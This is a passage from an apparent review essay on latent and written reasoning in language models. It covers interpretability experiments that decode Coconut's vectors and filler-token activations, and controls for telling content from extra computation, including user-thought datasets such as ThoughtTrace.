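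The models might have done well because of how they were trained. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, reason in words or reason in vectors. With training held constant, accuracy on the logic puzzles differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between answering immediately and reasoning in vectors. On arithmetic problems, reasoning in vectors ranged from 2.4 points less accurate than answering immediately to 5.9 points more accurate. Reasoning in words was 3.5 to 29.3 points more accurate than reasoning in vectors.

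In the original models, which could reason only in vectors, arithmetic did depend on them. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted Coconut's vectors into their ten most likely tokens, they found 30, 40 and 70 in the right order. Across the four models, they could find a complete correct solution this way for 65% to 93% of correct answers and 24% to 36% of wrong ones, if they also allowed numbers from the question. They found solutions to other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the method doesn't turn up just any solution they look for.

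Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't need the solution in advance. The method is to guess which calculation each vector represents, change a number in the question and check whether the vector changes as it should if the guess is right. For Coconut with GPT-2, this produced a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and 67% when it had to pass all three. They acknowledge that finding steps in the vectors doesn't prove that the model uses them. Both designs also learned from examples with written solutions, so they didn't have to infer the steps from text that left them out.

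In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered the vectors of similar models with up to 8 billion parameters. A linear map could largely recover the models' representations of written steps from the vectors, yet removing every vector changed only 10.7% of the answers. Transplanting all the vectors from one problem to another changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for transplanting written reasoning. Small edits designed to push the models towards a particular answer changed up to 24.1%. Chang and colleagues describe early vectors as critical to the outcome, but the removal test suggests that the models would usually give the same answer without them.

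### The writer's thought or extra computation?

The main objection to all these experiments is that z may help because it gives the model more computation, even if it is unrelated to the writer's thoughts. A transformer that writes 50 tokens before a reply can run 50 more passes through its layers, and that might help regardless of the tokens' content.

Extra tokens can help without carrying any meaning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes an experiment in which repeated filler tokens worked almost as well as written reasoning on an artificial problem that a model could split into parallel parts. Filler did not replace reasoning in which each step depends on the last. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), researchers decoded words from a model's activations at filler tokens, and a second language model used those words to identify the hidden intermediate results. With words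 decoded from Kimi K2, the second model succeeded at least 73% of the time on the tasks tested, but less than 5% of the time when given words decoded from a different problem. Kimi K2 was therefore using the filler positions to work on the problem.

Even detailed written thoughts may help a model for reasons other than their content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on correct reasoning with models trained on reasoning unrelated to the problem. The two groups performed about equally well, but the models trained on unrelated reasoning did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

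Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the objection. Zelikman and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which a model had a meaningless "pause" token in place of a thought. The token raised accuracy on commonsense questions only from 26.9% to 28.8%, and lowered it on school maths. But the earlier experiment used a different model and training, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

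A better control for the dialogue study would fine-tune the same model with filler tokens before each reply, as many as the thoughts contained. If the log-probability still rose from −1.72 to −1.24, the content of the thoughts would have contributed nothing. A second control would swap thoughts between conversations. A thought about a sick child should help predict the mother's reply, but not a reply about a lost cat. If swapped thoughts worked equally well, the improvement could not come from their description of the speaker.

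A thought could pass both tests and still not be the speaker's. "Mothers don't usually send sick children to the doctor alone" is relevant and helps predict the reply, but this mother may never have considered it. Two papers on simulated users discuss this problem. *TRACER* (2026) adds reasons to real conversations with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and warns that these are inferences from the dialogue, not the user's private mental state. *OmniSimulator* (2026) gives a similar warning, and adds that reasons written by a model that has seen the outcome may be rationalizations.

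To settle the question, researchers need a record of what people were thinking. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) provides one by pairing real conversations between people and AI models with the users' own reports of their thoughts, including why they sent each message. Suppose two users both write "make it shorter", one because of a word limit and the other because the draft was boring. If a model infers their thoughts from the earlier conversation, its guesses should match each user's report, not just the reason most people would give, and lead to different predictions about what each user says next.

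Users' reports may be wrong about their real reasons, as the shoppers' explanations were in Nisbett and Wilson's study. Training on these reports could also contaminate the test. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses the reports from *ThoughtTrace* to teach a simulated user to reason before it replies. This may well make the simulation more realistic, but the model has then read the thoughts that ordinary text leaves out, so its success couldn't show that a model can infer them from text alone.
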